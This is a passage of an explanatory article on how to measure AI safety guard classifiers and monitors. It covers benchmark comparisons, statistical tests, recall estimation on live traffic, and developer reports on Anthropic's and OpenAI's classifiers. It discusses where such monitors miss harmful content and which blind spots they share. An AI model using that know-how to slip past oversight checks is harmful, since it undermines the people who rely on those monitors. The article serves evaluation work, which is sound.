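| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (Exstill) | 88.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.9% | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.3% | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Exstill's guard and Qwen3Guard are one point apart in F1, but Qwen3Guard flagged more than twice as many of PHTest's harmless prompts and eleven times as many of OR-Bench's. The average F1 only partly reflects this difference, because two of the seven prompt sets it covers, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, have no harmless prompts.

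Exstill has an interest in the outcome. Like the Qwen team, Manohararajah and Thangarasa used the better mode for each test set. This favours guards with a "controversial" label, including their own, over Llama Guard 4, and means the F1 and false alarm columns may describe different settings.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their mean F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company, which tests AI models, did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, and the ranking includes several NVIDIA guards. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used, so others can check the set-up.

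The average F1 gives the three sets equal weight so that ToxicChat, with 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, does not dominate. But false positives still lower the average mainly through ToxicChat, because only about 7% of its prompts are harmful. If a classifier has 80% recall on every set and its false positive rate rises from 5% to 7% on each, F1 falls by about 1 point each on WildGuardTest and XSTest and by about 6 points on ToxicChat. ToxicChat therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the fall in the average. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, which are easier to interpret than the average.

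### One guard, four results

Different studies can report very different scores for the same classifier. ShieldGemma 2B did very well in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested guards on 1,100 harmful medical prompts, about subjects such as covert poisoning, and 1,000 benign questions from medical exams. The paper reports ShieldGemma 2B's recall as 98.5%, but the count given beside it is 1,044 out of 1,100, which is 94.9%.

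| Study | What ShieldGemma 2B judged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Medical prompts | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| Harsh and colleagues | Items from four public datasets | 45.5% | 11.9% |
| Young | Mostly jailbreaks and ordinary prompts | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Chatbot responses to nine kinds of attack | 16.2% | 12.9% |

In Suleymanov and colleagues' tests, ShieldGemma caught 34% of a separate set of 50 harmful responses. These figures don't show that ShieldGemma is especially good at detecting harmful medical content, because Li and colleagues tested it on prompts and Suleymanov and colleagues tested it on responses, which is a different task. Even within one study, results depend heavily on the test items. In Harsh and colleagues' tests, ShieldGemma caught 89% of the StrongREJECT requests and 38% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts.

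A guard model's accuracy can also depend on the template, the standard instructions placed around each prompt. Young ran five guard models on the same 1,445 prompts with seven templates. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one point. Using one template for every guard may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage. Using each developer's recommended template seems fairer, though it isn't always the best one. Llama Guard 3 1B did best with a template written for ShieldGemma.

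### Could the difference be chance?

Even in a fair comparison, one classifier may lead only because the test set happened to include items that suit it. The paired bootstrap estimates how easily this could happen. Górski and colleagues used it on the 333 Gadzi Język prompts they had kept for testing:

1. Draw 333 prompts at random from the 333, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
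2. Calculate both classifiers' F1 on the drawn prompts and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.

The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The test is paired because each draw scores both classifiers on the same prompts. A draw with many hard prompts therefore tends to lower both scores and affects the difference between them less.

For micro F1, Baszta's lead was 0.026, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.049. Bielik Guard did at least as well in 1.1% of the draws, which gives the p-value of 0.011. However, Górski and colleagues had compared five versions of their system with Bielik Guard on this benchmark. The more versions a developer tries, the more likely one is to look better by luck. The usual adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. This gives 0.055, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

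The interval for the difference in macro F1 ran from 0.263 in Bielik Guard's favour to 0.046 in Baszta's, so the test doesn't show which is better. Much of the uncertainty comes from the four vulgar prompts, which determine a fifth of the score. At its default threshold, Bielik Guard caught all four and raised one false alarm, giving it an F1 of 0.889 for vulgarity. If it had missed two, that score would have been 0.571 and its macro F1 would have been 0.064 lower, which is almost as large as the 0.070 difference between the tuned classifiers.

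Four examples are too few to estimate recall precisely, because a classifier that catches all four could have a true recall anywhere from 40% to 100%. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 harmful items in the category.

McNemar's test, which Young used, is a simpler paired test for accuracy. It ignores the items on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. If b is the number of items that only the first classifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

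(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose one classifier is two points more accurate than another on 1,000 items. If only the first is right on 60 items and only the second is right on 40, McNemar's statistic is 4.0 and the p-value is about 0.05. If those counts are 160 and 140, the lead is the same but the statistic is 1.3 and the p-value is about 0.25. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two accuracies alone, so they need the individual verdicts or at least these two counts.

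None of these tests detects bias. With 79,331 items, chance has little effect on Harsh and colleagues' overall figures, but a larger sample from the same sources would have the same doubtful labels and the same narrow range of safe texts.

### What a published comparison should state

Mozilla.ai keeps a register of benchmark scores for any-guardrail, its software for running guard models. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores may appear in the same ranking only if they match in all of these respects:

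| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Dataset and revision | ToxicChat, for example, exists in two versions |
| Label mapping | Qwen3Guard was first or tenth by recall depending on how "controversial" counted |
| Metric | An area under a curve is not an F1 score |
| Threshold policy | Baszta's lead in macro F1 on Gadzi Język became a deficit once both classifiers were tuned |
| Harness (the software that ran the test) | ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied by 21 points with the template |

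Each record also gives the source of the score and whether the classifier is known to have trained on the dataset. A missing score is left blank rather than set to zero.

Under this rule, readers cannot compare most published scores, including the four for ShieldGemma. Running every classifier again is expensive, but without doing so, a ranking partly reflects differences between laboratories. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reached the same conclusion about their own field. They withdrew a ranking of their system against other published systems because they had never run those systems under the same conditions.

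Matching fields are not enough to make a comparison fair. Two classifiers can share all five when one has trained on the test set, so the contamination entry should distinguish a clean audit from no audit. A comparison should also give:

- the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each classifier, from which readers can calculate other measures and adjust them for prevalence;
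- the number of harmful items in each category, with confidence intervals;
- each classifier's verdict on each item, where the content can be released safely, so that others can run paired tests;
- how many versions the developers tried on the test set, and who paid for the work.

### Can a ranking tell an operator what to choose?

Rankings change with the mix of items, the definitions and the thresholds, but some results hold up better than others. If one classifier catches more of the harmful items and flags fewer of the benign ones, it is better on that test set, whatever the prevalence of harmful items and however serious a miss is. On Suleymanov and colleagues' set of responses to attacks, WildGuard caught 94% of the harmful responses and flagged 15% of the safe ones, while Llama Guard 4 caught 79% and flagged 17%. ShieldGemma 9B caught 4% and flagged 14%, which is worse than flagging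 at random. An operator who needs to screen responses to jailbreaks has good reason to reject ShieldGemma 9B, at least in that configuration.

On Harsh and colleagues' items, WildGuard's advantage over Llama Guard 4 was no longer clear-cut. WildGuard caught 74% of the harmful items, compared with 33% for Llama Guard 4, but it also flagged 33% of the safe ones, compared with 11%. A ranking can't determine which is better, because that depends on the operator's traffic and on how many false alarms the service can tolerate.

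Choosing a classifier by its ranking alone is therefore hard to defend. Harsh and colleagues name Qwen3Guard the best performer and offer their results as guidance for real deployments, although it flagged 46% of their safe items. Young proposes judging guards mainly by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts, which would favour Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. But that model missed half of the harmful prompts and flagged a third of the benign ones, and a classifier that guessed at random would show no fall. Artificial Analysis, which publishes its own ranking, says no single guard is best for every product. The Polish results support this, since Qwen3Guard beats Bielik Guard on PolyGuard-PL but was much less precise than Bielik Guard on the 3,000 prompts from real users.

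Published comparisons are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. An operator can drop the classifiers that both miss more harmful content and raise more false alarms in tests resembling the intended use. The operator can then run the rest on the service's own messages, with each threshold set to allow the same share of false alarms.

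## Measuring a classifier on natural traffic

An operator with a shortlist still has to test each classifier on the service's own messages. Precision is easy to estimate, because reviewers only have to read a random sample of the flagged messages and count the harmful ones. Recall also depends on the harmful messages the classifier missed, which are much harder to find.

Classifiers are hard to measure on natural traffic partly because harmful messages are rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to read about 10,000 to find ten. Most operators therefore read only what a classifier has flagged. Wróbel and colleagues did this in their study of 3,000 Polish prompts, so they could measure precision but not recall. Privacy is another obstacle, because users don't expect strangers to read their conversations and an operator may have promised business customers not to keep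 copies. The law also restricts labelling. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most places, and that viewing many of them can damage an investigator's mental health.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Suppose a classifier flags none of n randomly chosen benign messages. Its false positive rate, F, may still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − F)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

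(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so F ≈ 3/n

If a classifier raises no false alarms on n benign messages, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. No false alarms in 300 benign messages means that the rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 benign messages with no false alarms.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that in a preliminary test on synthetic data, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all queries correctly. All of its errors were therefore misses, and the percentages imply that about 73% of the test queries were harmful. If the test had 300 queries, about 80 were benign, and the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, if one in 10,000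 queries were harmful, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong.

Anthropic infers from the result that the classifier would probably not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A larger synthetic test would not have proved this either, because the rule of three limits the false positive rate only for the kind of message sampled. Setting a limit for real conversations requires a random sample of them.

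The same rule applies to misses. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of a service's 990,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful. Up to 0.15% of the unflagged messages, or about 1,500, could still be harmful. The classifier's recall is then at least 73% if it caught 4,000 harmful messages, but could be as low as 3% if it caught only 40 because that kind of harm is very rare.

### Estimating recall from two samples

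To estimate recall, reviewers need one sample of flagged messages and another of unflagged ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages and its classifier flags 10,000 of them.

1. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged messages and find that 40% are harmful, so the classifier caught about 4,000 harmful messages.
2. They label 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages, also chosen at random, and find 2 harmful ones. That is 0.1%, so the classifier missed about 990.
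3. Recall is 4,000 / (4,000 + 990), or 80%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on reviewers finding only two harmful messages. With a count of two, the 95% range for the average count in samples of this size is 0.24 to 7.2. The number of misses could therefore be anywhere from about 120 to 3,580, and recall anywhere from 53% to 97%. Uncertainty in the 40% matters much less. If it came from 1,000 flagged messages, the number of harmful messages caught could be off by about 300, which would change recall by little more than one percentage point.

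The two samples measure the false positive rate far more precisely than recall. The classifier flags about 6,000 of the roughly 995,000 benign messages, so the rate is 0.60%. It would still be 0.60% if the classifier had missed 3,580 harmful messages instead of 990.

Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the recall estimate. If they wrongly call one benign message in a thousand harmful, they will find about four "harmful" messages among the 2,000 instead of two, and estimated recall will fall from 80% to 67%. A second and third person can quickly check every unflagged message that the first reviewer called harmful, since there are so few. Harmful messages that the first reviewer missed are harder to find, because someone would have to reread the whole sample.

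### Reading where the misses are likely to be

If the classifier gives each message a score, reviewers can better estimate how many harmful messages it missed without reading more. Missed messages often score just below the threshold, so reviewers can sample a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged messages and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 900 of the 990 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, and the other 90 are scattered among the remaining 980,000. Reviewers read 300 messages from the high-scoring group and find 27 harmful ones. Each message they read there represents 10,000 / 300, or about 33 messages, so they estimate 900 misses. They also read 1,700 of the remaining 980,000, each of which represents about 576 messages, and find nothing harmful. Estimated recall is then 4,000 / 4,900, or 82%.

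The table compares this design with simple random sampling and shows what happens when reviewers read more:

| Unflagged messages read | Harmful messages found | Estimated misses | Recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 2 | 990 | 80% | 53% to 97% |
| 300 high-scoring and 1,700 others | 27 and 0 | 900 | 82% | 57% to 87% |
| 20,000 at random | 20 | 990 | 80% | 72% to 87% |
| 1,000 high-scoring and 9,000 others | 90 and 1 | 1,009 | 80% | 72% to 83% |

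The ranges for the weighted designs combine a separate interval for each group. With 2,000 messages, weighting narrows the range by about a third. With 10,000, weighting gives a slightly narrower range than a random sample twice as large.

Without the weights, reviewers who found 27 harmful messages in 2,000 would wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed more than 13,000 and put recall at 23%.

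Most of the improvement in the second row is at the upper end of the range. The lower end hardly rises, because there could still be many misses among the 980,000 low-scoring messages even though the sample of 1,700 contained none. A single harmful message in that sample would have added 576 to the estimated misses and lowered estimated recall to 73%. Not reading any low-scoring messages would save effort, but it would mean assuming that no harmful message scores that low, and some well-disguised requests might.

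If a classifier returns only a label, reviewers can use another model's scores to choose which messages to read. The estimate is correct on average even if those scores are inaccurate, as long as every message has a known chance of selection. Poor scores only widen the range around the estimate.

All these ranges are valid only if the misses are independent. If one persistent user sent 800 of the 990 missed messages, a sample might include several of them or none, and the true uncertainty would be larger. Sampling users first, and then messages from each user, makes this clustering visible.

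### What a refusal rate measures

Developers rarely publish a classifier's recall on their own traffic. They more often publish the share of traffic it flags or blocks, which they can measure without labels. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for requests for help with weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

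*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Even if every change was an added refusal, the 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size is about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

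The 0.38-point increase in refusals may include some correct refusals, so it is not a false positive rate. The classifiers' alert rate was probably higher than 0.38%, because flagging a conversation that Claude would have refused anyway did not add to the increase.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier judges live traffic but does not block anything. In a million conversations, that would be 500 flags, whereas the older system would have added 3,800 refusals. The reduction in flags may be larger, since the older figure leaves out flags on conversations that Claude refused by itself. The comparison is rough because the two systems judged different traffic, and the 2025 classifiers screened only for chemical weapons, while the newer work also covers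 biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

A low alert rate is good evidence of a low false positive rate. Every false alarm is a flag, so if the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and nearly all traffic is benign, its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Establishing the same limit from labeled data would take about 6,000 benign conversations with no false alarms.

The alert rate doesn't show how many harmful conversations a classifier misses, since a switched-off classifier would have an alert rate of zero. It is also a poor measure of precision. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful and the classifier flags 500. Its precision is 20% if it catches all 100 harmful conversations, but only 4% if it catches 20.

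An alert rate can also help set a threshold. For earlier versions of their system, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This requires no labeling, because almost all of the conversations are benign as far as weapons are concerned. The resulting false positive rate applies to another service only if its users write similar messages.

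In a system with several stages, one stage's alert rate may have little to do with what users experience. In one two-stage version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. They set the second classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone. Most of the 10% therefore required some extra computation but was not refused.

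A shadow deployment blocks nothing, so it can't show how people respond to being blocked. A user whose harmless message is refused may reword it and try again, which can produce several false alarms instead of one. Others may give up on the subject or leave. Once a classifier starts blocking, its traffic therefore differs somewhat from the traffic on which the developers measured it.

### Messages, sessions and Claude Fable 5

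An alert rate also depends on the unit. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of messages and each session has ten. If the flags are independent, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 = 4.9%

If flags were independent, a classifier that flags 0.5% of messages would interrupt 22% of 50-message sessions. But flags are rarely independent, because someone who asks about a sensitive subject usually asks several questions about it. In the extreme case, the classifier would flag every message in one session out of 200 and none in the others. It would still flag 0.5% of messages, but it would interrupt only 0.5% of sessions.

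The figures for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, use several units. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safety classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each session had ten messages and each message was flagged independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of messages. When a classifier triggers, the system usually passes the request to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, rather than refusing it, so the user may still get a useful answer.

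According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, because the misuse of such a capable model in biology could be catastrophic. The classifier blocked a "safety margin" of content that was very likely benign, so many of its triggers were false alarms by design. Over several weeks, the developers rewrote its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In testing, the revised version of August 2026 reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

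The reduction in fallbacks of all kinds was 67% on Claude.ai but only 7% on the developer platform, where customers connect their own software to the model. The difference reveals how the traffic differs. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in both places and other kinds did not change, biology had accounted for 67/85 of all fallbacks on Claude.ai, or 79%, and for 7/85 on the developer platform, or 8%. The same revision could therefore transform the service for people using the chatbot while most developers hardly noticed it. (The launch figure counts sessions and the August figures count fallbacks, so multiplying them would not give a new trigger rate.)

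The later versions, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, also check every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, warns users to expect high fallback rates for offensive cybersecurity. It also names three areas where Anthropic's false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026: biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The page does not give the rates, which matter to customers partly because Anthropic charges for requests it blocks in these areas before the model has written anything, but not for requests it blocks that early in other areas.

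According to the help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a harmless message can trigger a fallback because of text the user did not write. Reviewers of sampled traffic who saw only the user's messages would sometimes mark a correct flag as a false alarm.

### What developers publish about misses

Anthropic has published much less about what the Fable 5 classifiers miss. It says only that it verified that the classifier revised in August would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use biology research. Without a recall figure, the 85% reduction is hard to interpret, because users would notice the same improvement whether or not the new classifier missed more harmful requests. Suppose that 1,000 biology fallbacks had included 10 harmful requests, and that the revision left 150 fallbacks. If all 10 harmful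 requests still triggered a fallback, precision rose from 1% to 6.7% with no loss of recall. If only five did, the revision let through half of the harmful requests the classifier used to catch, yet precision still rose to 3.3%.

There are reasons not to publish recall for a classifier like this one. Attackers could use an exact figure for each subject to decide where to concentrate their efforts. The estimate might also be too imprecise to be useful, since requests for help with biological weapons are so rare that reviewers could read many thousands of unflagged conversations without finding one.

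A search Anthropic ran after a failure illustrates the difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models on these platforms. A model later reviewed the exchanges for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read 62 of those and 30 random transcripts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers.

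Reading 62 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts gives only a rough idea of the rest. If staff had chosen the 62 at random and found all of them harmless, up to about 56 of the 1,197 could still have been harmful. Even reading all 1,197 would not have shown how many harmful transcripts the model missed. Estimating that requires a sample of the transcripts it did not flag, and even if a sample of 10,000 contained no harmful ones, up to about 40,000 of the 133 million exchanges could still be harmful.

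### Another classifier as the reference

Developers can avoid most human review by treating a stronger model's verdicts as the correct labels. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, did this for a monitoring method in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

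On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, so it caught a smaller share of the less urgent ones. If a fifth of the stronger classifier's flags were high-priority, for example, that share was about 74%.

Suppose the stronger classifier flags 10,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment then flags 7,800 of those and 1% of the other 990,000, which is 9,900 more. Self-assessment's precision, measured against the stronger classifier, is 44%. But the 9,900 "false positives" are conversations that only self-assessment flagged, and some may be harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed.

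Recall has the same problem. Suppose that 8,000 of the stronger classifier's 10,000 flags are correct, that it missed another 4,000 harmful conversations, and that self-assessment caught 78% of the 8,000. Its true recall depends on how many of the 4,000 it also caught:

| Of the 4,000 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, self-assessment caught | Measured recall | True recall |
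|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 52% |
| 78% | 78% | 78% |
| All | 78% | 85% |

The first row may apply if the two methods have the same blind spots, a risk with any labels written by a model. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier was one of those methods, some of the "false positives" were correct, and the published precision and recall understate self-assessment's performance in at least some cases. Neither possibility covers conversations that both methods missed. To estimate their number, people would have to label a random sample of the conversations that neither method flagged.

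Comparing a classifier with a stronger one still helps with the decision Zhang and colleagues faced, which was whether a method that uses little compute could do much of the work of one that uses more. For that decision, the stronger classifier's labels are the right standard, even where they are wrong.

### Offline and online results for an image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model's training and performance, for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has separate sections for offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of labelled images, and online evaluation, which uses images from real traffic. Another section explains how to interpret precision in the online evaluation. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety tools, calls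 this the first model card for a classifier of its kind and says it explains why precision can differ greatly between a held-out test set and real traffic.

A classifier's precision on natural traffic can be low mainly because harmful content is rare. If one uploaded image in 100,000 is abusive, even a classifier with 85% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag so many harmless images that more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

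For the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that switching would cut the number of flags by 48% while catching about as many abusive images, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. These figures are consistent. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10%. The new classifier would flag 520 images, 100 of them abusive, for a precision of 19.2%. Precision would rise by the same factor, 1 / 0.52 or about 1.92, whatever the number of abusive images.

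If two tools find the same number of abusive images in the same traffic, their recall is also equal, but you can't tell from the comparison whether it is 95% or 50%. The overlap between the images they found can narrow the range. If each found 100 abusive images and 80 were the same, there were at least 120 in total, so each tool's recall was at most about 83%. If the tools' misses were unrelated, the best estimate of the total would be 100 × 100 / 80, or 125, and recall would be 80%. But two classifiers usually miss many of the same images, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. The true total is then higher than 125, and recall is lower than 80%.

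Three companies that tested the classifier early also gave results to OpenAI, and each measured something different:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold, counting only images not already known |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company took action, which also depends on its rules for bans |
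| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one type of content |

The difference between 72% and one in four doesn't show that the classifier works three times as well at fal, because the companies have different users and a flag can be correct without leading to a ban.

The most worrying result in the card comes from images with known labels. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images tagged as showing Black people. They write that if the test set is realistic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

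The online comparison could not have revealed this gap. A missed image doesn't appear among the flags, so neither precision nor the number of flags would look unusual. To measure the gap on live traffic, reviewers would have to find enough abusive images of each group among the unflagged uploads, which might mean looking through millions of harmless private pictures.

OpenAI measured the classifier's offline recall partly on past cases from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse in the United States. Someone had already detected these cases, so if existing tools and reviewers tend to overlook some kinds of image, those kinds will be scarce in the test set too. Recall on the test set will then probably be higher than on everything users upload. ROOST makes a similar point about hotline statistics, which reflect how much abuse companies detect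 and report rather than how much there is.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar gaps, but nobody outside the companies can check, because other developers have not published model cards. They say one obstacle to publishing is fear of criticism or even legal liability. OpenAI's figures make its classifier look worse than those of competitors that publish nothing, although the competitors' classifiers may miss as many images or more.
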